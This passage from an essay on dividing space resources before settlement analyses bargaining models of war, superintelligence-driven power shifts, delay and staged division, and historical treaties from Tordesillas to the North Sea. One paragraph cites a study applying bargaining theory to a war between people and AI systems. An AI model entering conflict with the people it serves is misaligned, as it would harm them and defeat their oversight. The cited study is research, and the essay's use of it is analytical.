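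This also removes a benefit of slow shifts in power. In Powell's account, rapid shifts are the dangerous ones, because in a slow shift the declining side can collect its compensation over many years while it is still strong. During a pause, nobody collects any galaxies. Even if A's advantage builds up over 300 years, B receives nothing during the years when it is A's equal, so the whole pause has the same effect as a single large shift.

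A bigger prize makes the treaty more fragile as well. Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what the winner would gain, so *a* and *b* shrink as the stakes grow. Losing half the industry on Earth would be a tiny loss compared with 20 billion galaxies. If rebuilding delayed settlement by a century, the two parties would lose about one part in 50 million. For war to cost each side 0.1 at even odds, as in the example, it would need roughly a one-in-five chance of ending space settlement for everyone. A nuclear or biological war might be that dangerous. If it weren't, parties that valued every galaxy equally would break the treaty after almost any change in the odds.

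Most governments probably don't think like that, which is the best answer to this part of the objection. A government with diminishing returns would care far more about keeping its cities than about getting a second billion galaxies. In Moorhouse's insurance model, cautious powers accept an equal split until one side's chance of winning passes about 92%. They would also put more value on things they could have immediately, such as money, territory or a large part of the solar system.

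But transfers of that kind can shift the balance of power. Assadi imagines two countries that agree the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could settle by splitting the disputed resources 60:40, but the first country may make new demands once its share has made it stronger. Sunlight, asteroids and factories in orbit raise this problem during the pause, but distant galaxies don't, because nobody can use them yet.

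This can also work in the treaty's favour. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by giving away some of the sources of its new strength, because this may avert an attack. A could, for example, let B have enough of the solar system's energy to keep the odds roughly even. Powell describes another of Fearon's results, that when territory brings military power, the two sides never fight as long as each small transfer changes the odds only slightly. The stronger side makes a series of demands, each of which the other is just willing to accept. The parties would avoid a war, but B might still lose most of its galaxies.

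### Dangers when power stays level

The parties might try to avoid these shifts by agreeing to limit their growth or their weapons, but that agreement would have its own commitment problem. *Freeing Thucydides*, an online essay, observes that once a country has disarmed, its neighbours can break their promises at will.

Even if the balance held, the parties would have to spend resources on their own security, and Powell shows that this can also be a reason for war. Suppose A and B are equally strong, and each has to spend 6% of their combined resources on defence for as long as the other exists. Each can then enjoy 44% of the total. A war would destroy 10% of everything, but the winner could disarm and enjoy the remaining 90%. An even chance of that is worth 45%, so both would rather fight. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet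 Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war, or into "some form of dictatorial government". A division of settled galaxies could fail for the same reason if guarding them took a lot of resources.

An advantage to attacking first also leaves fewer stable divisions. Suppose war costs each side 0.1 and a surprise attack raises the attacker's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.58. Each side then needs a share of at least 0.48 to refrain from attacking, so only shares between 0.48 and 0.52 are stable. If surprise raised the chance above 0.6, no division would be stable. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have ruled out peace on their own, even in July 1914. He thinks it more plausible that they make other causes of war harder to manage.

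So far A and B have been single actors, but rulers can refuse a deal that would benefit their country. In Powell's model of this problem, a governing faction controls most of its country's wealth while in office and a small part after losing office. Suppose those portions are 90% and 10%. In peacetime the faction has a 50% chance of staying in power, but winning a war would raise that to 90%. If the country accepts half the prize, the faction can expect a quarter of the whole. If the country goes to war at even odds and the fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, the faction can expect about a third, even though the country's expected share falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Few governments could expect to stay in office through a long pause, so this may be a serious problem for any treaty whose benefits arrive at the end of one.

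### Superintelligence and the treaties signed before it

AI could cause the large, sudden shifts in power that are most dangerous in these models. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a conflict between people and AI systems and gives several reasons to expect such shifts. AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities may appear abruptly, and AI may speed up its own development. A rapid change leaves the declining side less time to rearm, find allies or reach a settlement. The same reasons apply to a conflict between two states if one has much better AI.

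In the September 2025 essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney considers what this would mean for treaties. When a country breaks a treaty, others usually become less willing to trade with it or help defend it. But Delaney thinks that a country that develops superintelligence alone would have a better than even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. It might do so by outgrowing the rest of the world, inventing new weapons or destroying its rivals' ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Nobody could then punish it for abandoning an earlier treaty, including one that divided space.

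*Demonstrating Restraint* makes a similar point about what it calls the power shift problem. The gains from exploiting such an advantage may outweigh even substantial commitments. For example, a government that had deposited a trillion dollars as security for its good behaviour might gladly give up the money for another 10 billion galaxies.

A reader who had investigated the question replied to Delaney that the chance of such dominance was below 10%. The reader thought almost none of the military capabilities people expect from superintelligence would reliably stop a nuclear power from retaliating. Outdoing the best human hackers would be very hard, and there may be defences against drone swarms.

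The difference between the two estimates could decide whether B should sign. Suppose B expects A to develop superintelligence first. A might then gain a decisive advantage and take everything. Otherwise the treaty holds and B keeps its half. If the chance that A takes everything is 50%, the treaty is worth 0.25 to B, while fighting at once is worth 0.4. If the chance is 10%, the treaty is worth 0.45, so B should sign. The two options are equal at 20%, which is well within the range between Delaney's estimate and the reader's. Both estimates are only judgements about weapons that don't exist yet, so it would be rash to rely on either.

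Even if the sceptical reader is right, A might not need complete dominance to demand more. Better drones and cyberweapons could raise its chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.65, which is enough to break an equal split if each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. Nuclear weapons make the split harder to break because they make war more destructive. If each side would lose 0.3, the split would survive until A's chance of winning passed 0.8. The split's stability therefore depends heavily on whether nuclear deterrence survives the arrival of superintelligence.

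It is also unclear whether governments would fight to prevent the shift. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews a forecast by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that great powers would use cyberattacks, or even physical strikes on data centres and power supplies, to stop a rival from racing to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this. China and the United States, the leading countries, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless. Policymakers with no experience of superintelligence may also dismiss it as science fiction. One reader of Delaney's essay expected superintelligence to look mostly like a benign commercial product, with military uses that would attract little notice at first.

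Preventive war may therefore be less likely than the models imply. But B's share is no safer, because a government can still lose from a shift in power that it overlooks. Delaney notes that satellite images can reveal the size of a rival's data centres but not the algorithms they run. B might not find out how far it had fallen behind until A asked for new terms.

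## The case for leaving space undivided

Some people would refuse to sign a treaty dividing space today even if it could be enforced for as long as the parties wanted. They think that nobody yet knows enough to decide who should own the galaxies, and that an unbreakable treaty would make a mistake permanent.

### What waiting can buy

Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. Suppose there are two ways to divide space, and people are 60% sure that the first is better. Choosing the worse one would lose half the value of the future. If they choose the first now, they can expect 80% of the best outcome (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5). If they wait and reflection reveals the right answer, they get all of it, so the option value is 20% of the best outcome. Using Ord's figures, a 10,000-year wait would lose about two parts in a million, so waiting is better if the chance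 that reflection succeeds is above one in 100,000.

People have a lot to learn about how to divide space. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill asks whether everyone should get an equal part, and what that would mean for future generations, past generations and digital people. He also asks how much should remain as nature reserves, how much individuals should own, and how much people should govern together. He says he has no good answers, and he favours delaying large-scale extraction and settlement.

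The delay could be a ban on owning certain space resources, a rule that claims need the approval of many countries, or just a widely shared norm. It could take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's, or once AI had started to improve itself very rapidly. New space laws could also require international agreement for any claim beyond the solar system. MacAskill thinks an advocate might get such a clause adopted without much resistance, probably because few officials expect it to matter in their lifetimes.

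But the option is worth much less if the wrong people exercise it. In the example above, suppose the strongest party might ignore what everyone has learned and impose a division worth only 30% of the best outcome. Waiting is then better than choosing now only if the risk of this is below about 29%. A ban on claims doesn't reduce that risk much by itself, since the parties can keep growing at different rates while they obey it.

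MacAskill expects the world to reject delay anyway. The likely default is "seizers keepers", where the first country or company to grab resources keeps them indefinitely. Settlement may start only a few years after people realise it is coming. 80,000 Hours explains that delay is hard to negotiate because companies have a growing industry to protect and governments fear that an adversary will dominate space.

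### Terms that expire

MacAskill also wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them. A law might last for 20 years, or until computers had done a certain amount of work, which would be a better measure if AI were doing most of the thinking. The idea goes back at least to Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living.

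MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements. After five years they started negotiating permanent ones, which came into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

A space treaty could similarly cover only the resources people expect to use in the next 20 years. Each side would risk less by signing it. But Forethought points out that if one party is stronger when the treaty expires, the new terms will reflect its strength. Both sides know when that will happen, so they may race to improve their bargaining positions, and the original deal may then break down.

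The risks of a temporary division depend heavily on what happens if the parties can't agree to renew it. If the division lapses and anyone may claim anything, the party that would win the scramble can dictate the new terms. If the old shares stay in force until everyone agrees to change them, anyone who benefits from them can block a change and make the temporary division permanent. The parties could instead return to a ban on all claims, but then whichever party is growing faster has a reason to stall. Intelsat's members had much less to fear from a bad renegotiation, because the permanent terms would not decide any country's share of the universe.

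*Bootstrapping to viatopia* applies the same approach to very short periods. ("Viatopia" means a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.) The country leading in AI might pause development for a month, find that it needed longer, and extend the pause. Or it might invite every country to a one-month convention to write a constitution that covered the allocation of space. The delegates could adopt temporary rules for a year and then meet again. They would not have to agree at the outset to deliberate for centuries, and they would have better advice each time they extended the process.

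The essay also describes a sinister version of this process, "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that can secure itself for 10 years uses that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. A reader objected that a series of longer and longer constitutions looks like the same thing. The difference is presumably whether the people living under the rules can still vote them down. With a temporary division of space, the holders of the shares would be the ones voting on renewal.

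### Ownership and use

Dividing space may be the decision that the pause is supposed to postpone. Almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and MacAskill says in *How to Make the Future Better* that choosing who owns them may amount to "decisions about almost everything that will ever happen".

Supporters of early division can reply that deciding who owns a galaxy doesn't decide what the owner does with it. Forethought suggests that early agreements could cover only ownership, not use. A country guaranteed half of the galaxies could spend a thousand years deciding whether to fill them with cities or leave them wild.

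This answer works for an owner who wants to change its own mind, but the division still fixes how much weight each owner's conclusions will carry. Unless reflection leads everyone to the same view, half of space will follow one government's opinion and half the other's, including any mistakes that reflection failed to correct. People might also conclude that nobody should own a galaxy, or that digital minds deserve most galaxies. An owner who agreed could give its share away, but one who disagreed could keep it.

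Perfect enforcement makes this worse. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that AI systems could enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if both parties came to regret it. The parties could avoid this by allowing amendments that both of them accept. But that wouldn't help if only one of them regretted the treaty, and it wouldn't help anyone who had never been a party to it.

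A stronger safeguard is to let an outsider cancel the deal. Forethought suggests that the signatories could name a future AI model as judge and agree to void the deal if the model finds that they misjudged it, given what they could have known at the time. This would help with honest mistakes, but a party that had grown stronger since signing would gain from any cancellation, so it would have a strong incentive to influence which model is chosen and what the model is asked.

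### Permanent owners

Other objections concern the people who would hold the shares. One, from a forum reply to the AI 2040 scheme, is that if people can use energy to extend their lives, the owner of one galaxy would live about a thousandth as long as the owner of a thousand. This difference would result from how wealth happened to be distributed in the decade when AGI arrived.

This inequality is less alarming than it sounds. A human body runs on about 100 watts, and the Milky Way gives off enough energy in 10 billion years to power one body for about 4 × 10⁴⁵ years, if somebody could store it all. Few people who could live that long would feel cheated because a neighbour could live even longer. The inequality matters more to somebody who wants to create or support as many lives as possible, since the thousandth galaxy can support as many as the first.

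The critic has a stronger argument about permanence. A poor person today can hope to earn more, but that may no longer be possible when machines do all the work. Someone who made a bad sale might then never recover. Both the critic and Forethought compare this with Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling through hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a few insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

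Galaxies might be cheap too. If all the reachable galaxies together were worth as much as everything people own today, each would cost roughly $25,000. A person's two galaxies would then sell for $50,000, about 27 years' income for someone living on $5 a day. Selling could make sense for that person and still leave the buyers with most of the universe. In the AI 2040 scenario, fewer people would sell out of need, but they would have no more experience pricing a galaxy than Russians had pricing a factory. If buyers paid too little, a later government might also declare the sales unfair and reverse them.

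This is mainly an argument against basing shares on wealth and letting people sell them. It would apply just as much to a division made in a thousand years, and an equal division made now could avoid it.

The worry about autocracy is more about timing. If the United States and China fixed their shares now, an authoritarian government could gain secure control of a large part of the universe and of everyone who ever lived there. A later division might exclude that government or come after it had fallen. The share would presumably belong to the country and not to its present rulers, so a reformed government would inherit it. The danger is that those rulers could stay in power permanently. According to Forethought, AI could give them permanently loyal soldiers and officials, and accurate lie detectors to use on everyone else.

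If that happens, waiting may not help much, because the regime would also survive the pause and might be stronger when the bargaining started. Delay is better only if the regime is likely to change during the pause and a guaranteed share would make that change less likely. A claim to distant galaxies seems unlikely to prop up a government on Earth, though a treaty that also gave its rulers early access to solar energy might.

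Ordinary citizens could cause similar trouble. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one reader was uneasy about handing much of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics. Another replied that dogmatic settlers would be unlikely to keep the same doctrine for more than a couple of thousand years, and that religious toleration had worked better than religious war. But believers might tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and others might copy them to prove their own loyalty. If the technology works, a few people could start the practice, and a long pause would give it more time to spread before anyone divided space.

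An early division would also leave out people who don't exist yet. If the population stays at ten billion and people live for about 80 years, 1.25 trillion people will be born during a 10,000-year pause. Those alive at the signing would make up less than 1% of everyone who lived during it. MacAskill also expects nearly all future beings to be digital, and a division among today's humans would give them nothing unless an owner chose to share.

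Leaving the shares open for newcomers would bring back the incentive to copy digital people, and Forethought sees the same problem with a rule of "one AI instance, one vote". The parties could count all copies of one mind as a single claimant, but people might get round this by creating many slightly different minds that agreed with them. It would be safer to set aside a fixed part of space for later claimants, who would then compete only with one another for it. The parties would still have to guess how much to set aside.

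### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest way to prevent bad sales is to forbid sales. The critic of AI 2040 would make each person's share inalienable, so that nobody could sell it, borrow against it or lease it for a thousand years. Many legal systems already apply such a rule to kidneys and some pension rights, and nobody may sell themselves into slavery. The rule would also give some protection against parties that become powerful later. An enforcer that guards property but allows gifts won't stop a strong party from threatening a weak one into "giving" away its galaxies. If the enforcer refuses to recognise any transfer, the strong party gains nothing from the threat.

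A ban on transfers would prevent good trades as well as bad ones. Suppose Ann cares 100 times as much about the Milky Way as about everything beyond it, and Ben cares 100 times as much about everything beyond it. If each owns half of both, each has 50.5 points out of a possible 101. If Ann gives Ben her distant galaxies in return for his half of the Milky Way, each has 100. Under a ban, both would have only about half of what they could get by trading. People might still trade influence over how to use the shares, much as legislators trade votes, but Forethought expects the law to restrict any arrangement that lets money buy political power.

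Forethought suggests a less drastic option, in which society might let people commit no more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim. This cap would limit the damage from a foolish deal to a tenth of the person's share, but it would also limit Ann and Ben, in the example, to a tenth of the gain from their swap. The cap could rise as people came to understand what they owned. Lawmakers could also require people to pass a test showing that they understood a trade before making it, but whoever wrote the test would have a lot of power over everyone else's property.

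Dividing space does not by itself stop an owner from using a galaxy badly. The AI 2040 scheme's rules against slavery and torture are meant to prevent this, but its supplement acknowledges that even an advanced superintelligence might need to think hard about where the boundaries lie. For digital minds, someone would have to work out which computations involve suffering. The parties could leave these questions to the long deliberation, but then they would be agreeing to a division without knowing how much freedom it gave them.

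Such rules also require far more surveillance than property rights do. A guard can protect a border by watching for departing ships, but it can detect torture inside a computer only by inspecting what the computer is doing. In *A nightwatchman on every probe*, Forethought proposes a superintelligent enforcer in every settled star system, strong enough to overpower the inhabitants. Forethought calls this a lock-in event because bad rules would be hard to change later, and warns that a flaw shared by all the enforcers could endanger every colony at once. It would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the enforcers would stick to a narrow code. It also suggests delaying the launch of probes until people have thought carefully about the rules, so using enforcers would not remove the need for a pause.

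Exit rights might need less supervision. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* suggests that inhabitants could have the right to leave a society they disliked. Leaving a galaxy would be much harder than leaving a country, because Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away. The right would therefore be useless unless every region kept some refuge close by. It also wouldn't help people whose rulers had designed them never to want to leave. The same commenter thinks a rule against brainwashing would be harder to write than one against slavery.

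### Markets in place of a pause

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Goldstein and Salib reject both the pause and most alternatives to private property. They argue that markets and democracy are the best institutions for managing the far future, including the settlement of space, and that a long reflection might be illiberal in practice. An economy that grows by 3% a year becomes more than 360 times as large in 200 years. If people want 200 years to prepare for a change of that size, they first have to prevent it, which might mean banning space settlement and AI development.

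They say reflection may just mean the debate that liberal societies have had for centuries, but then it is unclear what its supporters want to add. Or people could ask a superintelligence to do millions of years of thinking in an hour. If its conclusions seemed outrageous, society would have to either obey it, which would be illiberal, or let it argue its case like anyone else, and it might persuade nobody.

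The objection about growth works well against a pause that freezes the whole economy, but is much weaker against a ban on claiming other stars. If humanity's energy use grew by 3% a year, it would match all the sunlight that falls on the Earth in about 325 years and the Sun's total output in about 1,050 years. A ban on interstellar claims could therefore last roughly a thousand years before it stopped ordinary growth, as long as people could use the rest of the solar system. That would leave time for a great deal of reflection, but it would not stop the parties from growing apart.

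Goldstein and Salib also worry little about who owns space first. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates the world market today. Trade moves resources to those who can use them best, and an owner who hoards a resource encourages others to invent substitutes. If a company still gains too much power, a democracy can break it up. They conclude that clear, medium-sized holdings for individual owners usually work best, even if the first owners are just those who got there first.

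The comparison with Standard Oil is not very reassuring, because the United States government was stronger than Standard Oil. A country that seized most of the solar system could be stronger than every other government combined. Countries also tend to keep territory longer than companies keep market share. Forethought points to Russia, which expanded about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and is still powerful, largely because of the land it inherited.

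Their economic argument also leaves the main question open. They expect AI to make bargaining so easy that people will trade their way to an efficient outcome whatever the initial division. If so, that division still decides who becomes rich, because those who received less have to buy what they want from those who received more. Easy bargaining also weakens their objection that equal shares make deals hard to reach and let stubborn owners hold out. They can reply that a democracy may redistribute wealth through taxes, but two sovereign powers that have divided the galaxies have no common government to collect them.

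Supporters of an early division have a good reply to the fear that it would leave nothing to trade. If two parties both want as many galaxies as possible, neither will give one up for anything less than an equally good galaxy. But one party might be better at building ships and the other at building computers, so by trading these, each could get much more from its own galaxies even though the number it holds stays fixed.

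Another possibility is never to divide space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nations to appropriate it, but Common Wealth's *Star Wars* describes a dispute over whether the ban also covers private owners and resources already extracted. The article argues that the political left should defend space as humanity's common property. Ternier's *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth* looks at how common governance might work for materials near the Earth, with rules for access and sharing the benefits, and leans towards a model based on the regulation of deep-sea mining.

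Goldstein and Salib object that common ownership weakens the incentive to put resources to good use, though they accept that communities can sometimes manage shared resources themselves. Common ownership also might not end the race for power. Somebody has to decide what happens to a galaxy that everyone owns, and if a council decides, the parties will compete for seats on it. To prevent that, they would have to fix the distribution of votes in advance, which would be almost as hard as fixing the distribution of galaxies.

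### Dividing in stages

One compromise is to divide some of space now and the rest later. The AI 2040 supplement suggests distributing it in tranches of 10%, the first at once, the second after a century, the third after a millennium, and so on. If the first division turned out to be unfair, people could correct the method before the next one.

Suppose the parties allocate a fraction *f* now, of which one party gets a share *s*. The rest is divided later according to power, and by then that party is strong enough to claim a share *p*. Its final share is

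*f* × *s* + (1 − *f*) × *p*.

If two parties split a tenth of space equally now, and one party can later claim 80% of the rest, that party ends up with 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 77% of the total, compared with 80% if nothing had been divided early. The early division protects its rival from only a tenth of the shift in power.

| Fraction allocated now | Stronger party's final share | Weaker party's final share | Final share gained from each extra 10 points of power |
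|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 10 points |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.23 | 9 points |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 5 points |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 point |
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |

So leaving more space undivided gives the parties flexibility but makes the outcome depend more on power. To limit the stronger party to 55%, they would have to allocate five-sixths of space at the start, which would leave little to correct later.

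Spreading the tranches over a long period makes the problem worse. Suppose the two economies that start out equal and grow at 3% and 2% a year divide each tranche in proportion to their output at the time. The faster-growing party gets half of the first 10%, about 73% of the next 10% after a century, and practically all of the remaining 80% after a millennium, for a total of about 92%.

The critic of AI 2040 suggests dividing space by distance instead. People would allocate everything within 1,000 light years now and hold a new competition or civic process for each further shell of the same thickness. The first shell contains about 10 million stars, far less than a trillionth of the total, and reaching the edge of the affectable universe would take 16.5 million rounds. The allocation of nearly all of space would therefore depend on how well the later rounds resist pressure from the powerful.

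Dividing even a small first tranche can be valuable to a cautious party. If a tenth of space is divided equally and the winner later takes all the rest, the loser has 5%, or about a billion galaxies. In Moorhouse's example with 10,000 units, the loser has 500 units instead of 1. On the logarithmic scale, 500 units are worth 2.7 and an equal half is worth 3.7, so the loser gets almost three-quarters of the value of an equal half. The gap in value between winning and losing also falls from 4 to about 1.3. As with other partial agreements, a party that values every galaxy equally gains much less.

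Dividing space in stages isn't always a sensible compromise, though. Suppose people divide a fraction *f* of space now and the rest later, and that they waste a fraction *m* of what they divide now because they know too little, and a fraction *k* of what they divide later because the strong dominate. The total loss is *f* × *m* + (1 − *f*) × *k*, so they should divide everything now if *m* is smaller than *k*, and wait if *k* is smaller. Dividing in stages makes sense if they can't tell which is smaller and want to avoid the worst result, or if they learn something from the first round that improves the next.

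The parties could also try to make the later rounds depend less on power. Suppose they agree now on a procedure that would award equal shares, and differences in power later distort it only halfway, so that the stronger party gets 65% of the later tranches instead of 80%. If a tenth of space is divided equally now, the stronger party's final share falls from 77% to about 64%. If power couldn't distort the procedure at all, the result would be an equal split, but the parties would then have divided everything in advance and only postponed delivery.

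What goes into the first tranche may matter more than its size. The formula treats *p* as a given, but dividing the solar system's energy evenly at the start might keep power more even later. The solar system contains a negligible fraction of all the stars, and the parties already know much more about it than about any distant galaxy. They could then leave the galaxies undivided while they deliberated, with less risk that one party could take them all at the end.

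## What earlier divisions of unsettled territory show

Governments have several times divided land or seabed before occupying it, and sometimes before anyone knew what was there. None of these deals closely resembles a division of the galaxies, but some lasted long enough for one side to grow stronger or discover that it had the better half.

A division can fail in two ways. A signatory may grow more powerful and renege, which is the danger in Fearon's and Powell's models, or someone who never signed may take the territory.

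### Two lines around the globe

In 1494, two years after Columbus first crossed the Atlantic, Spain and Portugal agreed at Tordesillas on a line from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. The treaty (University of Groningen, *The treaty of Tordesillas June 7 1494*) gave Portugal whatever it found to the east, including lands "to be found and discovered hereafter", and Spain whatever it found to the west. Neither would send ships across the line to explore, trade or conquer. If a ship accidentally found land on the wrong side, its rulers had to hand the land over at once. The two crowns also asked the pope to censure anyone who broke the agreement.

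Portugal and Castile had no good way of locating their line. According to Guampedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas*, the Portuguese wanted to measure from the westernmost island and the Castilians wanted to use their own league. Even if they had agreed, sailors could not measure longitude reliably at sea until the eighteenth century. The uncertainty became a serious problem after 1521, when Magellan's expedition reached the Moluccas, the clove islands of modern Indonesia, and both crowns claimed them.

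In 1529, at Zaragoza, Charles V of Spain sold Portugal his claim to the Moluccas for 350,000 ducats. The contract, translated in Project Gutenberg's *The Philippine Islands, 1493-1803*, is careful. The negotiators drew a second line on an agreed chart, 297.5 leagues east of the Moluccas, and the line would not move even if the islands turned out to be somewhere else. Charles or his heirs could cancel the sale by returning the money. If spices of doubtful origin reached a port, officials would hold them until a joint expedition had checked where they came from. Portuguese captains could seize and punish trespassers, and Charles promised to punish any who escaped to Spain.

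Portugal bought out Spain's claim to the Moluccas, but a modern map puts the islands on Portugal's side of the Tordesillas line already. That line, at about 46.6° west, continues on the other side of the globe at about 133.4° east, and the Moluccas lie west of it, near 127° east. The Philippines were also on Portugal's side of both this line and the later Zaragoza line, but Guampedia's *Treaty of Zaragoza* records that Spain tried to settle there in 1542 and succeeded in 1565.

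The difference between the two attempts was a return route across the Pacific. At the time of the first, ships could sail from Mexico, but nobody had found a way back. Andrews (2024), in *‘Requeiro huma duas e tres vezes’*, describes how that expedition, under Ruy López de Villalobos, twice sent a ship home, but it came back both times. The men struggled to get food, largely because the Portuguese encouraged local people not to supply them. In 1544 they moved to the Moluccas, which Villalobos admitted his orders forbade him to enter. A Portuguese fleet arrived in October 1545, and within two weeks he had agreed to leave.

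Then in 1565 Andrés de Urdaneta, a friar and navigator, sailed back to Mexico, so Spain could now supply a colony. Three years later a Portuguese commander ordered the settlers out of Cebu. Their leader, Miguel López de Legazpi, replied in letters reproduced in *The Philippine Islands, 1493-1803* that his king had told him both to go to the Philippines and to respect the treaty, and so must think the islands were Spanish. Legazpi offered to leave if the Portuguese would sell him two ships. Instead the Spanish moved to another island and asked Mexico for help, according to a later letter summarised by Project Gutenberg. Spain kept the Philippines until 1898.

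Spain was able to break the second line without becoming much stronger than Portugal overall, because one discovery let it stay in territory where it had no right to be.

### How Portugal got most of Brazil

Portugal crossed the first line in South America. In *Repercusiones de la Unión Ibérica en los confines de la América Portuguesa*, Álvarez Iglesias (2014) explains that the Spanish concentrated on areas with silver and left much of the interior to whoever would go there. From 1580 to 1640 one king ruled both countries, so the border mattered even less. Raiders from São Paulo went inland to capture slaves and look for gold, while missionaries moved up the Amazon. In the 1690s, Portuguese Carmelites took over missions founded by a Jesuit from Spanish Quito and expelled the Jesuits. Prospectors later found gold in Goiás and Mato Grosso, on Spain's side of the line. Roughly two-thirds of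 modern Brazil lies west of the line.

Private adventurers and religious orders carried out much of this expansion, so Lisbon could benefit without declaring war. A space treaty between governments could fail in the same way if a company or sect sent out probes and its government declined to call them back.

By the 1740s Spain had little to gain by insisting on the old line, because doing so would have put its own possession of the Philippines in doubt. In the 1750 Treaty of Madrid, Spain and Portugal replaced the line with a rule called *uti possidetis*, under which each generally kept what it already held. They used rivers and mountains as borders and exchanged a few places. Portugal would give up Colonia del Sacramento, a smuggling port across the river from Buenos Aires, in return for seven mission towns east of the Uruguay River.

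The Portuguese also had better maps, and used them dishonestly. Ferreira (2007), in *O Mapa das Cortes e o Tratado de Madrid*, shows that the map Lisbon supplied for the talks put southern Brazil about 3.5 degrees too far east, although a Portuguese mathematician had already measured its position quite accurately. The error, about 330 kilometres at that latitude, made Portugal's gains look smaller. The Spanish negotiator complained several times about his lack of maps. Álvarez Iglesias gives less weight to Spanish ignorance, because Madrid had reports from its own experts. He thinks Spain gave way because it faced a skilful Portuguese negotiator, Alexandre de Gusmão, and knew it couldn't populate the land.

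The new treaty required about 30,000 Guaraní people to leave the seven missions, according to *Madrid, Treaty of (1750)*, and many fought. Spain and Portugal annulled it in 1761, after 11 years, but the Portuguese stayed in the Amazon and the interior and built forts there. Burkholder, in *San Ildefonso, Treaty of (1777)*, notes that Brazil did not settle the last of its borders until the twentieth century.

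This history supports the sceptics, since the final shares in South America mostly followed occupation. But Spain and Portugal never agreed to delay settlement. They divided the land and then let their people settle it as fast as they liked, so Portugal could gain territory a village at a time. If both had kept settlers out until an agreed date, Portugal would have had to take the land in one obvious grab, which Spain might have resisted.

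### The countries that never signed

The Map as History's *the treaties of tordesillas 1494 and saragossa 1529* notes that no other European power recognised either treaty. Francis I of France supposedly asked to see the clause in Adam's will that left the world to the Spanish and Portuguese. France and England colonised much of North America, nearly all of which was on Spain's side of the line. The Dutch took Ambon, in the Moluccas, from Portugal in 1605 and held part of Brazil from 1630 to 1654. By then the pope's censure did not deter Protestant governments.

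The people who already lived in these places had not signed either. Álvarez Iglesias names several peoples in Brazil whom the colonists wiped out or drove from their lands. As far as anyone knows, other galaxies have no inhabitants, so dividing them would be less objectionable in that respect.

### The secret protocol of 1939

On 23 August 1939, Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with a secret protocol that divided eastern Europe between them. The line ran along Lithuania's northern border and then through Poland, following the Narew, Vistula and San rivers. Finland, Estonia and Latvia were on the Soviet side, and Germany declared that it had no political interest in Bessarabia, then part of Romania. These countries were settled, with tens of millions of inhabitants, but neither party had yet occupied the territory it was dividing, and each promised to respect the other's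 future share.

Germany and the Soviet Union kept to their August 1939 pact for a while. In September they agreed to redraw the line between their shares, giving Germany more of Poland and the Soviet Union most of Lithuania. In January 1941 Germany sold the Soviet Union its claim to the remaining strip of Lithuania for 7.5 million gold dollars, three weeks after Hitler had ordered preparations for an invasion of the Soviet Union. Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, 22 months after the pact was signed, while Soviet trains were still delivering grain and oil to Germany.

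Germany's alternative to keeping the deal had improved. In 1939 it wanted to avoid fighting in the east and the west at the same time. After France surrendered in June 1940, Germany faced no large army on land in the west, and Hitler expected to defeat the Soviet Union quickly. German planners also expected the Red Army to get stronger as it rearmed, which gave them a reason to attack soon. Forethought doubts that reputational costs and one-off sanctions can preserve a deal when breaking it is attractive, and they had no visible effect in this case.

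Hitler had written about taking land in the east since the 1920s, so he probably never meant to keep the 1939 protocol with Stalin for long. The protocol is therefore weak evidence of what happens when two governments sign a treaty sincerely and one later becomes more powerful. It is better evidence that a government can misjudge its partner, because Stalin dismissed many warnings of the German attack.

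### Oil under the North Sea

The countries around the North Sea divided its seabed in the 1960s, after they had found some gas but before they had found any of its large oil fields. Under the 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf, the default border was the line equally far from both coasts, which applied unless neighbours agreed otherwise or there were special circumstances. Britain and Norway adopted such a line in March 1965, and Norway and Denmark did so that December.

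Norway benefited greatly from this. Britain could have argued that Norway's shelf ended at a deep trench close to the Norwegian coast, but British ministers wanted drilling to start soon and accepted the middle line. In 1969 the Phillips oil company confirmed a huge field at Ekofisk, in Norwegian waters about 50 kilometres from the Danish sector. In 1974 drillers found the even larger Statfjord field, which crosses the British-Norwegian line. The 1965 agreement required the two governments to negotiate over any field that crossed the border. They did, and about 85% of Statfjord's oil went to Norway.

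Britain had nuclear weapons and more than ten times Norway's population, but it did not try to move the line they had agreed on in the North Sea. Denmark also kept to its agreement with Norway, although some Danes still regret it. Law helped by providing a starting point and a way to settle disagreements. The equidistance rule puts a boundary at equal distances from each country's coast. West Germany rejected it because its curved coast would have left it with a small wedge of seabed. West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands took the dispute to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 1969 that the rule did not bind West Germany. In the negotiations that followed, West Germany got a larger area that reached the middle of the sea.

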